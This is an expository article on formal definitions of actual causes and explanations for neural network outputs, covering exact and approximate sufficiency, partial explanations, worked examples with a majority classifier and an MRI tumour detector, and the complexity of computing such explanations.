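# Approximate causal explanations of model behaviour: definitions and scalable computation

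## What an exact causal explanation of a model's output is

A causal explanation of a model's output names the inputs, or the internal parts of the model, that brought the output about. To test an explanation, we change the named inputs or parts, run the model again, and see whether the output changes. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have long tried to define what it means for one event to cause another. Researchers in explainable AI want to account for the outputs of trained neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights that no engineer chose. Together they have produced precise definitions of explanation, but nobody can apply them exactly to a network of useful size. Practical methods therefore accept some error, which is defined relative to the exact definition.

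Correlations take much less computation to find than causes, but they don't show what caused an output. Suppose a classifier labels photographs, and sofas appear far more often in the photographs it labels "cat" than in the rest. Cats sit on sofas, so a network whose output depended only on ears and whiskers would show the same correlation. To find out whether the sofa in a photograph affected its label, we would have to paint out the sofa and run the network again. A correlation also describes many inputs, while someone asking for an explanation usually wants to know about one. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, give the example of smoking: "smoking causes cancer" describes a general tendency, but a patient with cancer wants to know whether their own smoking caused it. Causation of one particular event by particular facts is called actual causation,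 which the definitions below try to capture.

### Treating a network as a causal model

To work out what would have happened under a change, we need a model of how variables affect one another. A structural causal model has exogenous (background) variables, whose values are set outside the model, and other variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the variables that affect it. A context is one setting of all the exogenous variables. If no variable affects itself through a loop, the context determines all the other values, which can be computed in order, starting with the variables that depend only on exogenous ones.

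An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a chosen value, leaves the other equations unchanged, and lets the effects follow. This gives the equations a direction that ordinary algebra lacks. If the equation for X is X = U + Y, then changing Y changes X, but setting X to a new value doesn't change Y. A correlation between X and Y is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which variable affects the other.

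Trained networks fit this framework unusually well because their structural equations are known, whereas those for a patient or an economy are hypotheses. The weights define each activation as a function of earlier activations, so anyone with access to the network can override one activation and recompute the rest. Researchers still have to choose which variables to include in the causal model.

A causal model of a classifier can include only the inputs and the output. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern) uses one variable per pixel and one for the label. The context determines the pixels, and a single equation for the whole network gives the label from the pixels. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant based on masking, which replaces part of an input with a neutral or substitute value. Each pixel's variable is 1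 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if it is masked, and the output variable is 1 when the label matches that of the unmasked image. Neither model requires access to the network's internals.

Both models assume that changing one pixel leaves the others alone, but the two papers disagree about whether this is reasonable. Chockler and Halpern regard the assumption as generally false in practice, since pixels that show a cat's ear should have pixels showing an eye below them. In the later paper, Chockler and colleagues reply that this correlation comes from how photographs are produced, and that covering the ear does not alter the eye. They seem right if the question is what the classifier does with an array of numbers, because one can edit a single number and leave the rest unchanged. The assumption does not hold for a loan application, where a change in someone's income would also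 change their spending.

The other choice is to include internal components, such as hidden units, as variables. The definitions apply to neurons as well as pixels. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) gives an example in which two people vote on a measure that passes if at least one is in favour, and a machine adds up the votes before the result comes out. The tally sits between the votes and the result, as a hidden unit sits between the pixels and the label. If both people vote yes, the measure passes, but forcing the tally to 0 would make it fail, so the tally counts as a cause of the result alongside the votes.

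### Suzy, Billy and the definition of a cause

Under the obvious test for a cause, which lawyers use, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This usually works, but the philosopher David Lewis gave the standard counterexample. Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, yet it fails the test because the bottle would have shattered without it.

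The model has five variables, each 0 or 1. The context decides whether Suzy throws (ST) and whether Billy throws (BT). The other three have equations:

- SH = ST (Suzy's stone hits if she throws)
- BH = BT and not SH (Billy's stone hits the intact bottle if he throws and Suzy's stone has not hit)
- BS = SH or BH (the bottle shatters if either stone hits)

In the context where both throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. If we intervene to set ST to 0, SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1, and the bottle still shatters. Setting BT to 0 instead also leaves it shattered, since Suzy's stone still hits. The but-for test therefore wrongly implies that neither throw caused the shattering.

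The repair is to notice that Billy's stone did not in fact hit the bottle, and to hold that fact in place while changing Suzy's throw. Set ST to 0, hold BH at its actual value of 0, and the bottle survives. The same trick does nothing for Billy. The one fact that could help would be Suzy's stone missing, and it didn't miss: SH is actually 1, and holding it at 1 keeps the bottle broken. (All this depends on having SH and BH in the model. With only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy play identical roles and no definition could separate them.)

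Halpern's definition builds this move in. A set of variables X with actual values x is an actual cause of an outcome φ in a given context if three conditions hold:

- AC1. X = x and φ are both true in that context.
- AC2. There are other values x′ for X, and a possibly empty set W of other variables, such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values makes φ false.
- AC3. X is minimal: no smaller set contained in X also satisfies AC1 and AC2.

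AC1 only requires that the cause and the outcome both happened. AC2 is the counterfactual test. The variables in W, held at their actual values, are the contingency (some papers call it the witness), and when W is empty AC2 is just the but-for test. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes a cause as a but-for cause, conditional on something true. It also notes that holding variables fixed is useful beyond the example of stones and bottles. Suppose an applicant's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through how reliable the lender thinks the applicant is. Holding perceived reliability at its actual value while changing gender isolates the effect that runs through salary.

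AC3 requires a cause to be minimal, which excludes unnecessary events. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. Minimal causes of the same output can still differ in size. Suppose an output is 1 when A is 1 and at least one of B and C is 1, and all three are 1. Then A = 1 is an actual cause by itself, and B = 1 together with C = 1 is another.

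The restriction to actual values in AC2 is the 2015 modification. Earlier versions, which Halpern and Pearl developed together, let the contingency set variables to values they never had. These versions needed an extra clause to prevent wrong results, and sometimes still gave them. In one of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. The earlier versions count the antidote as a cause of survival, because it would have mattered had there been poison. The modified version counts it only as part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. The restriction seems especially useful for neural networks, where a great many pixels could probably be made decisive by setting the others to strange enough values. Halpern argues only that the definition handles the known cases well, not that it is the correct one, and rival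 definitions remain in use.

### From causes to explanations

An actual cause tells a person what would have had to be different. Someone who asks why a classifier produced a label may want to know something else, namely what was enough to produce it. For this Halpern defines a sufficient cause, which Chockler and Halpern state in four conditions. The first (SC1) repeats AC1 and the last (SC4) is minimality again. The two in between are new:

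- SC2. At least one member of X is part of an actual cause of φ in the context.
- SC3. Setting X to x makes φ true in every context.

SC3 is not enough by itself, as Billy's throw shows. If Billy throws, the bottle breaks whatever Suzy does, so his throw satisfies SC3. But in the context where both throw, his throw is not part of any actual cause, so SC2 excludes it.

An explanation is a sufficient cause relative to a set K of contexts, which stands for the situations that somebody considers possible:

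- EX1. In every context in K where X = x and φ both hold, at least one member of X is part of an actual cause of φ; and in every context in K, setting X to x makes φ true.
- EX2. X is minimal: no smaller set contained in it satisfies EX1.
- EX3. In at least one context in K, X = x and φ both hold.

The definition includes K because what counts as an explanation depends on what the audience already knows, an idea that Halpern and Pearl took from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. In Gärdenfors's example, a man with lung cancer worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. The asbestos explains his illness only to someone who didn't already know about the job. Halpern and Pass therefore add an optional fourth condition, EX4, that K should contain a context where φ holds and X = x does not. For image classifiers, K is simply the set of images being considered. It might contain every possible image,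 or only the original image and all partial coverings of it, and the choice can change which pixels count as an explanation.

Chockler and Halpern prove that, in models where the inputs don't affect one another, SC2 follows from the other conditions, provided that the context can set the inputs to any values, that the inputs include everything feeding directly into the output, and that at least one setting of them changes the output. In a setting that changes the output while altering as few inputs as possible, the altered inputs form an actual cause. They must include a member of X, because if X had kept its values, then by SC3 the output would not have changed.

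Under these assumptions, and if every input is considered possible, finding explanations means finding minimal sufficient sets. A set of input variables is sufficient if keeping them at their actual values leaves the output unchanged, whatever allowed values the other variables take. This definition doesn't involve contingencies, and one can test whether a set meets it by running the model, which is a large part of its appeal.

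### A classifier with three inputs

Suppose a classifier has three binary inputs, A, B and C, and outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. None of the inputs affects another. The actual input is (1,1,1), so the output O is 1. Chockler and Halpern use the same rule in an example about arsonists, where a forest needs two dropped matches to burn.

Changing A alone gives the input (0,1,1), and the output is still 1. Holding B or C fixed makes no difference, because both are already 1 and neither depends on A. The same is true of changing B or C alone, so no single input is an actual cause. Changing A and B together gives (0,0,1), and the output becomes 0. This satisfies AC2 without a contingency, and AC3 holds because changing either input alone would not have changed the output. The pair A = 1, B = 1 is therefore an actual cause, and by symmetry so are the other two pairs.

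To test sufficiency, we instead fix some inputs and vary the others. With A fixed at 1, the input (1,0,0) still gives 0, so A alone is not sufficient. With A and B both fixed at 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of C, so A and B together are sufficient.

| Set | Output if every member changes to 0 | Actual cause? | Output if the members stay at 1 and the rest vary | Minimal sufficient set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
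| {A} | 1 | No | 0 or 1 | No |
| {A, B} | 0 | Yes | Always 1 | Yes |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | No, contains {A, B} | Always 1 | No, contains {A, B} |

Changing A on this input does not change the output, even though A is strongly correlated with the output over the eight possible inputs. The output is 1 in three of the four cases where A is 1 and in one of the four where A is 0.

The causes and the minimal sufficient sets are the same three pairs under the majority rule, but they can differ under other rules. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one vote is enough to elect a candidate. If all three voters vote for the candidate, each vote is sufficient by itself, and the only actual cause is all three votes together. If the rule required unanimity, each vote would be an actual cause by itself, and the only sufficient set would be all three votes. In general, when inputs don't affect one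 another, every actual cause shares at least one member with every sufficient set. Otherwise one could change the cause while leaving the sufficient set untouched, and the output would stay the same, so the supposed cause would not be a cause.

What counts as an explanation also depends on the set K. When K contains all eight inputs, A = 1 and B = 1 together are an explanation. For someone who already knows that C = 1, K contains only the four inputs that remain possible, and A = 1 is an explanation by itself.

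Adding internal components to the causal model can change which inputs count as causes. Suppose the classifier computes the majority with two hidden units, P and Q. P is 1 when exactly two inputs are 1, Q is 1 when all three are, and the output O is 1 when either unit is. On (1,1,1), P is 0 and Q is 1. If we set A to 0 and hold P at its actual value of 0, Q and the output both drop to 0. A = 1 is now an actual cause by itself, with P in the role of Billy's stone, so the pairs are no longer minimal. A classifier that added the inputs in one hidden unit and compared the sum with 2 would have the same outputs on all eight inputs, but A = 1 would not be a cause. Halpern gets the same effect by adding variables to a forest-fire example. He considers it a feature, because whoever puts the mechanism into the model presumably cares how the outcome came about. The causes of an output are therefore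 defined only once the variables have been chosen. With just A, B, C and O, the causes here are the three pairs.

### What an exhaustive search has to try

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) describes the direct way to find every actual cause of a network's output. The search goes through the candidate sets from smallest to largest, skipping any that contains a cause already found. For each remaining candidate, it changes the values of the set's members and tries every possible contingency.

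Each variable in such a trial either changes, stays at its actual value, or follows its own equation. With n binary variables that makes 3ⁿ combinations, minus the 2ⁿ in which nothing changes. For n = 3 this gives 27 − 8 = 19 trials, of which 12 are for single inputs, 6 for pairs and 1 for the triple. In the majority classifier, holding an input at its actual value has the same effect as leaving it alone, so the contingencies make no difference and trying the seven candidate sets would be enough. Testing every non-empty set for sufficiency also takes 19 runs, because each single input is tested under four settings of the remaining inputs, each pair under two, and the triple once. The shortcut of trying only seven sets doesn't work for this test.

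Nineteen is a small number, but the total roughly triples with each added variable. At 20 variables it is about 3.5 billion, and at 28 about 2.3 × 10¹³. Strobel and colleagues optimized an exhaustive search using methods that included the skipping rule and running trials in batches on a graphics processor. The search took a median of 92 seconds with 20 variables, and with 22 no run finished within the 180-second limit. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels. If each pixel is either masked or not, the number of candidate sets, before counting contingencies, has about 15,000 digits.

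A cleverer search can skip most of these trials, although hardness results make a fast method for all cases unlikely. There may also be too many causes to list. In *Actual Causality*, Halpern considers an election in which 11 voters all choose the same candidate. Changing the result requires changing six votes, and any six will do, so each of the 462 sets of six votes is an actual cause. With 101 voters there are about 2 × 10²⁹ causes, too many for a program to list even if it could find them all instantly.

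## Where an explanation can be allowed to be wrong

Exact explanations are slow to find and often too long to read. Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, illustrate the length problem with a simple classifier whose exact explanations are quick to compute. The first of its 1,000 binary inputs has a weight of 1,000, and the other 999 have a weight of 1 each. The output is 1 when the weights of the inputs set to 1 add up to at least 1,250. If every input is 1, the smallest sufficient sets have 251 members, the first input and any 250 of the others. But if we fix only the first input at 1 and toss a coin for each of the rest, about 500 of them will come up 1. That is twice as many as required, so the output stays 1 with a probability above 0.999999.

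Most people would surely prefer the explanation with one input, even though it fails in a few contexts. A definition can allow this kind of error. It can also allow the output to change slightly, the explanation to include unnecessary inputs, some contexts to go unchecked, or the explanation to misdescribe what happens inside the model. These errors have different consequences for the user, and one method can make several of them at once.

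### Sets that are sufficient with probability δ

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, replaced "the output never changes" with "the output rarely changes". Let f be the classifier, v the actual input, and S the set of input variables that the explanation names. Draw a random input x, with every variable independent and every value equally likely. S is a δ-sufficient set if

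Pr( f(x) = f(v) | x agrees with v on S ) ≥ δ.

To compute the left-hand side, count the possible inputs that agree with v on S and find the share that have the same output as v. At δ = 1 this is the exact definition of a sufficient set. (Wäldchen and colleagues call these sets δ-relevant, and other papers call them δ-sufficient reasons or probabilistic abductive explanations.)

The original definition covers binary inputs and outputs. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (Izza, Huang and colleagues, 2022) extends it to inputs with more values and to more than two classes. In one of its examples, a decision tree has three inputs and 32 combinations of values. To guarantee the class of one instance, we have to fix the first and third inputs. Fixing only the third leaves 16 combinations, 15 of which have the same class as the instance, so the third input is enough at δ = 0.93.

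The majority classifier works the same way. On the input (1,1,1), fixing A at 1 leaves four possible inputs, and only (1,0,0) changes the output, so A = 1 preserves the output with probability 3/4. At δ = 0.75, fixing one variable is therefore enough, while the exact definition requires two. At δ = 0.5, even the empty set qualifies, because four of the eight possible inputs give 1.

The user gives up any guarantee about a particular case. Subercaseaux and colleagues imagine a bank customer who receives a 0.95-sufficient set as the reason for a rejected loan, and take this to mean that the bank would also reject 95% of applicants with the same features. That would be true if applicants were spread evenly over all possible profiles, but real applicants are not. Among the people who apply with those features, the bank might accept nobody, or it might accept half. The explanation also doesn't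 indicate who the exceptions are.

Some definitions put a tolerance on δ itself. Subercaseaux and colleagues accept a set if it is a smallest δ*-sufficient set for some δ* between δ − ε and δ + ε. They argue that the customer won't care whether her explanation holds for 95% of applicants or for 94.9997%. A bank that worries about misleading her can aim for δ + ε/2 with a tolerance of ε/2, so that the probability never falls below δ. Wäldchen and colleagues instead use a gap, where a test must accept sets with probability at least δ and reject those with probability at most δ − γ, but may give either answer in between. This seems to give up little, since any estimate of the probability from sampling will have some error anyway.

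### Halpern's partial explanations

A δ-sufficient set relaxes sufficiency and has no condition about causes. Halpern's definition of explanation has both a necessity condition and a sufficiency condition, and his partial explanation relaxes them separately. It needs a probability distribution over K, the set of contexts that somebody considers possible. As Chockler and Halpern state it, X = x is a partial explanation of φ with goodness (α, β) relative to K if:

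- EX1′. Among the contexts in K where X = x and φ both hold, the probability that some member of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ is at least α. Over all of K, the probability that setting X to x makes φ true is at least β.
- EX2′. X is minimal: no smaller set contained in it meets both bounds.
- EX3′. In at least one context in K, X = x and φ both hold.

α bounds the necessity condition and β the sufficiency condition. In an example from Gärdenfors, Victoria has a tan, and someone explains it by her holiday in the Canary Islands. But she might have found only cloud there and got the tan at a salon. If it was sunny on 90% of the occasions when she both went and came back with a tan, then α can be as high as 0.9. The bound β applies to how often sending her to the Canaries would produce a tan, whether or not she actually went.

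Suppose the majority classifier has uniform inputs, K contains all eight contexts, and φ is "the output is 1". A = 1 and φ both hold on (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (1,1,1). On (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), changing A alone changes the output, so A = 1 is an actual cause. On (1,1,1), A = 1 is part of an actual cause, together with B = 1. The necessity condition therefore holds in all three contexts, and α = 1. Setting A to 1 in each of the eight contexts gives an output of 0 only in the two where B = C = 0, so β = 6/8 = 3/4, and A = 1 has goodness (1, 3/4). The pair A = 1, B = 1 has goodness (1, 1), but EX2′ rules it out as a partial explanation at the lower bounds (1, 3/4) because A = 1 already meets them.

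α requires only one member of X to be part of a cause, and that cause may include facts outside X. Halpern (2024) explains in *Mathematical Explanations* that, to make φ true in every context, we may have to add facts to the explanation that play no part in causing φ in some of those contexts. Many good explanations would therefore fail if every member of X had to be part of a cause in every context.

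In the majority example β equals the probability in the definition of a δ-sufficient set, but the two are calculated differently. A δ-sufficient set conditions on the named inputs having their actual values. To calculate β, we instead intervene to set X to x in every context in K, including those where X has some other value. The results agree when the inputs are independent. Suppose instead that the majority classifier has a fourth input D, which it ignores, and that D is 1 exactly when at least two of A, B and C are 1 (like the sofa in the photographs of cats). Conditioning on D = 1 raises the probability that the output is 1 from 1/2 to 1, while intervening to set D to 1 leaves it at 1/2. D is also never part of an actual cause, so it fails any α above 0.

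Wäldchen and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing all the inputs independently, but using their formula with real data instead of the uniform distribution would bring it back. Intervening also has a drawback, since it tests the classifier on combinations that may never occur, such as D = 1 with A, B and C all 0. For a causal explanation, that drawback seems worth accepting.

The necessity condition, measured by α, also identifies pixels that rarely affect the label despite a high β. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, an image has one special pixel and 2n ordinary ones, each 0 or 1. The label is 0 when an even number of the ordinary pixels are 0, except when the special pixel is 1 and none of the ordinary pixels is 0. Images with an even number of 0s among the ordinary pixels have a total probability of 0.9, and the special pixel is 0 half the time. Setting the special pixel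 to 0 gives the label 0 with probability 0.9, so β = 0.9. But the special pixel matters only when every ordinary pixel is 1. With ten ordinary pixels, this is one of 512 even patterns, so α is 1/512 if those patterns are equally likely. Without setting the special pixel, the label would still be 0 about 89.9% of the time. A test of sufficiency alone at 0.9 would nevertheless accept this pixel.

Chockler and Halpern showed that when the inputs don't affect one another, exact sufficiency guarantees necessity under mild conditions. They note that their theorem has no obvious counterpart for partial explanations, because α and β can be satisfied in different contexts. Anyone who relaxes sufficiency therefore has to check necessity separately.

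### Outputs that move a little

Many classifiers produce a score as well as a label, and we might not mind if the score changes slightly. Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, keep the inputs in S at their actual values, draw the rest at random to get a new input y, and measure the expected distortion:

D(S) = E[ ½ (f(v) − f(y))² ].

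The next step is to find the smallest set S with D(S) ≤ ε. Its size, as a function of ε, is the rate-distortion function R(ε). The name comes from data compression, where a shorter file gives a worse copy. Here S corresponds to the compressed file, and the change in the score is the distortion.

If the output is always 0 or 1, D(S) is half the probability that the output changes. The condition D(S) ≤ (1 − δ)/2 is then the same as δ-sufficiency when the random values come from the uniform distribution. On (1,1,1), the majority classifier has a distortion of 1/4 with nothing fixed, 1/8 with A fixed, and 0 with A and B fixed. R(ε) is therefore 2 for ε < 1/8, 1 for 1/8 ≤ ε < 1/4, and 0 for ε ≥ 1/4.

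With continuous scores the two conditions differ, because the average distortion doesn't determine how often the label changes. Suppose the original score is 0.9 and scores above 0.5 count as "cat". If the score always drops to 0.8, the distortion is 0.005 and the label never changes. If the score drops to 0.4 in 4% of draws and stays at 0.9 otherwise, the distortion is again 0.005, but the label changes 4% of the time. A score that always drops from 0.52 to 0.48 has a distortion of only 0.0008, but the label changes every time. A user who accepts this tolerance knows that the score stays close on average, but can't tell from D(S) alone whether the decision would have been the same.

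### Inputs that the explanation does not need

An explanation can be perfectly reliable and still too big. The set of all the inputs is sufficient for any output, for instance, and explains nothing. There are several ways to require that a δ-sufficient set S contains no unnecessary inputs, which Izza and colleagues distinguish:

- S is locally minimal if removing any single input takes the probability below δ.
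- S is subset-minimal if no smaller set contained in S is δ-sufficient.
- S has minimum size if no δ-sufficient set anywhere has fewer members.

For exact sufficient sets, local minimality and subset-minimality are equivalent. A sufficient set stays sufficient when we add an input, so if a smaller set inside S were sufficient, we could add back all but one of the missing inputs and still have a sufficient set. This argument fails when δ is below 1, because fixing one more input at its actual value can lower the probability.

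Fixing more inputs can make the output less likely to be preserved, as in a five-input linear model from Subercaseaux and colleagues. The weights are 5, 1, −3, 2 and −1, the output is 1 if the weighted sum is at least 5, and the actual input is (1,0,0,1,1). Fixing the first input preserves the output with probability 1/2. The fifth input is 1 and has a negative weight, so it lowers the weighted sum, and fixing it as well reduces the probability to 3/8.

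A locally minimal set can therefore contain inputs that it doesn't need. Take a classifier with two inputs, each of which can be 1, 2 or 3, that outputs "yes" only when both are 1 or neither is. On the input (1,1), fixing both gives "yes" with certainty, while fixing just one gives it with probability 1/3, so the pair is locally minimal at δ = 1/2. But with nothing fixed, five of the nine combinations give "yes", so the empty set is δ-sufficient and neither input was needed. In experiments by Izza and colleagues, the locally minimal sets they computed were usually subset-minimal too.

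A looser condition allows S to be up to c times the size of the smallest δ-sufficient set. In the example with 1,000 inputs, c = 2 at δ = 1 would allow an explanation with 502 inputs, half of them unnecessary. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that this concession is separate from lowering δ, since one can insist on the exact probability and accept a set that is too large, or relax the probability and insist on the smallest set. The user of an oversized set can still rely on its prediction, but can't conclude that an input mattered just because the set includes it. For example, a loan applicant who may only want to know whether the bank held her age against her couldn't find out from seeing age in the set.

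### Contexts that nobody checks

Exact sufficiency requires setting X to x to make φ true in every context in K. A method may test this only for a smaller set K′ contained in K and assume the rest. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, set out the possibilities for images. The cheapest is to test a single context, in which every pixel outside the explanation is masked. A stronger condition requires the label to survive every partial masking of the remaining pixels. A third uses a chosen set of masks, which may include other photographs, so that the explanation appears pasted onto them. If K′ contains every possible context, the definition becomes the exact one. (They also use the symbol δ, but for a minimum share of the classifier's original confidence, not a probability.)

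The single test is not enough, because showing a classifier more of an object can change the label it gives. Kelly and Chockler found a photograph of a ladybird in which a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, to give the label "ladybug". When they uncovered a few more pixels, the label changed to a kind of newt, although ResNet50 labels the whole photograph "ladybug".

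For the majority classifier, one test is enough if the masking value is 0. Changing an input from 0 to 1 never lowers the output, so if a set of 1s keeps the output at 1 when everything else is 0, it does so whatever the other inputs are. A and B together pass this test and A alone fails, as they should, but with a masking value of 1 even the empty set would pass.

This error is worse than a δ below 1 in one respect. A 0.95-sufficient set fails at most 5% of the time under a stated distribution, but a set that passed a single test could fail in almost all the untested contexts, and the test doesn't measure how often. Leaving out contexts isn't always an error, though. Someone who already knows that C = 1 can ignore the inputs where C = 0, and then needs only A = 1. An analyst who dropped those inputs to save time would get the same explanation, but it would mislead a reader who didn't know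 that C = 1.

### The wrong mechanism

The conditions so far only compare inputs with outputs, so an explanation can satisfy all of them and still be wrong about the inside of the network. To limit this error, we pair each intervention on the network with one on a simpler model meant to describe the network, and require that the outputs of the network and the simpler model differ with probability at most η.

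The earlier network computes the majority of three inputs with two hidden units, P (exactly two inputs are 1) and Q (all three are). One possible explanation is that P is 1 whenever at least two inputs are 1 and that the output copies P. This gives the right output on all eight inputs. We can test it by running the network on one input, replacing P with its value on another input, and checking whether the output becomes the majority of that other input, as the explanation predicts. The prediction holds for 53 of the 64 ordered pairs of inputs and fails for 11, so η would have to be at least 11/64. The explanation is good enough for predicting the output from the inputs, but it could mislead someone who plans to edit the network, because it wrongly implies that removing Q would never change the output.

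### Explaining "no tumour"

The probabilities α and β depend on how likely each context is, and Chockler and Halpern give an example where this causes serious problems. A classifier labels brain MRI scans "tumour" or "no tumour", and a doctor may well want an explanation of "no tumour". The formal definition is the same when explaining an absence. For β, setting the chosen pixels to their values should usually give "no tumour". For α, the chosen pixels should include one that we could change, perhaps along with others, to get "tumour".

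But fewer than 1% of people develop a brain tumour in their lifetime, and far fewer have one at any given moment. Chockler and Halpern consider a single pixel in a scan labelled "no tumour". In some other scan, the same pixel has a different value and helps to explain the label "tumour". In a typical population, most scans that share the pixel's present value are labelled "no tumour", because nearly all scans are. Changing the pixel, together with the others from that explanation, typically produces "tumour". The pixel therefore scores highly on both α and β, yet nobody would accept it as the reason for believing that the patient is healthy.

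A simplified detector shows how large the effect is. Suppose that a brain has 100 sites, that a proportion p of patients have a tumour at exactly one of them, with each site equally likely, and that a tumour makes every pixel at its site bright. The detector is always right. One dark pixel rules out a tumour at its site, and making all the dark pixels there bright would give "tumour", so α = 1 for any dark pixel. If the explanation contains one dark pixel from each of n sites, then β = 1 − p(1 − n/100). With p = 1% a single pixel has goodness (1, 0.9901), although it has ruled out only one site in a hundred. The number of pixels that a minimal explanation needs varies widely with p and β:

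| Proportion of patients with a tumour | β = 0.9 | β = 0.99 | β = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| 10% | 1 | 90 | 99 |
| 50% | 80 | 98 | 100 |

Chockler and Halpern propose combining two remedies. They take the probabilities from scans of patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour, which moves us down the table, and they require α and β to be very close to 1, which moves us to the right. Both push the explanation towards covering all the likely sites, as a good explanation of "no tumour" should. The formula shows that the allowed error, 1 − β, has to be well below p, or the explanation can ignore most of the brain. When only 1% of patients have tumours, for example, an explanation can meet a threshold of 0.99 while covering almost none of the brain.

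A complete explanation of this kind is long, whereas a radiologist explaining the same scan to a colleague would point to the one or two most suspicious regions and say why they are harmless. To get something similar, Chockler and Halpern suggest making β small enough that a minimal explanation covers only the most likely regions. If half of all tumours occurred at five of the 100 sites, and half of patients had a tumour, β = 0.75 would give an explanation with five pixels. So β should be very near 1 to keep out irrelevant pixels but lower to keep the explanation short, and the definition doesn't settle which matters more.

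Their alternative is to restrict K to contexts in which the unsuspicious regions are white or some other neutral colour. White would be an odd choice here, since tumours look light on these scans. The restriction also requires someone to know which regions are suspicious. A radiologist does, but one purpose of explaining a classifier is to find out whether it relies on the same regions. If the detector had learned to react to a bright artefact in a corner of the scan, the restriction would replace that corner with a neutral colour and hide the fault.

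Prior knowledge can also shorten the explanation. If doctors know the size of the smallest tumour, a grid of dark patches spaced too closely for a tumour to fit between them rules out a tumour everywhere. This works because tumours are light. The same approach wouldn't explain why a photograph contains no cat, since cats come in many colours. Chockler and Halpern leave a full algorithm for later work. They remark that existing tools can't explain absences because they start by ranking the pixels, and no pixel stands out when a tumour could be anywhere.

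These remedies seem to leave the analyst too much choice, at least if the analyst reports only the explanation and its score. By varying p and β within reasonable limits, the analyst can justify an explanation of anywhere from one to a hundred pixels for the same scan and detector. Chockler and Halpern could fairly reply that the exact definition also depends on K, and that an explanation for a doctor should depend on what doctors see. That justifies letting the analyst choose contexts, but not after seeing which explanation results. It would help if analysts chose the distribution and thresholds in advance and reported how often the output occurs with nothing fixed, since a β of 0.9901 is barely higher than a base rate of 0.99.

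## How hard exact and approximate explanations are to compute

For neural networks, lowering δ from 1 to a value such as 0.95 gives up a guarantee without making the smallest set easier to find in the worst case. Accepting a set several times larger than the smallest doesn't make the search easier in the worst case either. Some other concessions do help, and separating the work of checking a proposed explanation from the work of finding one makes it easier to see which.

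Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the running time has to grow with the problem's size in the worst case:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size.
- NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
- co-NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has such a proof.
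- DP contains the problems that join an NP question to a co-NP question and ask whether both answers are "yes".
- Σ₂ᴾ is like NP, except that the program checking the proof may consult an imaginary helper that answers any NP question instantly.
- PP contains the problems that ask whether at least half of all possible inputs pass some quick test.
- NPᴾᴾ is like NP, except that the program checking the proof has a helper for PP questions.

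A problem is hard for a class of problems if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The standard NP-complete problem is satisfiability, which means deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with AND, OR and NOT is true under at least one assignment of values to the variables. Deciding whether the formula is false under every assignment is co-NP-complete. Most researchers believe that neither problem has a polynomial-time method, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

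### Deciding whether something is an actual cause

Halpern's definition requires that changing a set of variables, under some contingency, alters the outcome (AC2), and that no smaller set would do (AC3). Deciding AC2 is in NP because one run of the model can check the proposed new values and contingency. AC3 is in co-NP because finding a smaller set that works disproves it. Halpern proved that deciding whether both conditions hold is DP-complete. With a single variable, there is no smaller set to rule out, and the problem is NP-complete.

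In the proof for single variables, the difficulty comes from choosing the contingency. The proof uses a formula over X₁ to Xₙ and adds a variable X₀ that every Xᵢ copies. The output Y is 1 when X₀ is 1 and the formula is true. In the actual context X₀ is 0, so Y is 0. To test whether X₀ = 0 caused this, we change X₀ to 1, which changes every copy to 1 except those the contingency holds at 0. Choosing a contingency is therefore the same as choosing an assignment, and X₀ = 0 is a cause exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula.

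The problem is harder under the older definitions, which let a contingency use values that never occurred. It is Σ₂ᴾ-complete under the original definition, or NP-complete if all variables are binary, as Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2002) report in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*. It is Σ₂ᴾ-complete even for single variables under the updated definition, according to *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014).

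Explanations are easy to compute for some models because of how their variables connect. For the original definition, Eiter and Lukasiewicz give polynomial-time methods for causal trees, in which each variable directly affects only one other, and for graphs whose variables form a chain of layers. A program can recognise either structure in linear time. Neural networks are also layered, but the methods for layered graphs are fast only when layer size has a fixed limit, and a network's layers can have thousands of units.

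In other models, causes are easy to decide because of what the equations compute. Safety engineers use fault trees, diagrams in which AND and OR gates combine the failures of components into the failure of a system. For example, a lock that a keeper opens for migrating fish stays shut if the electricity fails, or if the public and the operator both fail to raise the alert. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) proves that deciding causes in fault trees takes polynomial time under Halpern's modified definition but is NP-complete under both older definitions.

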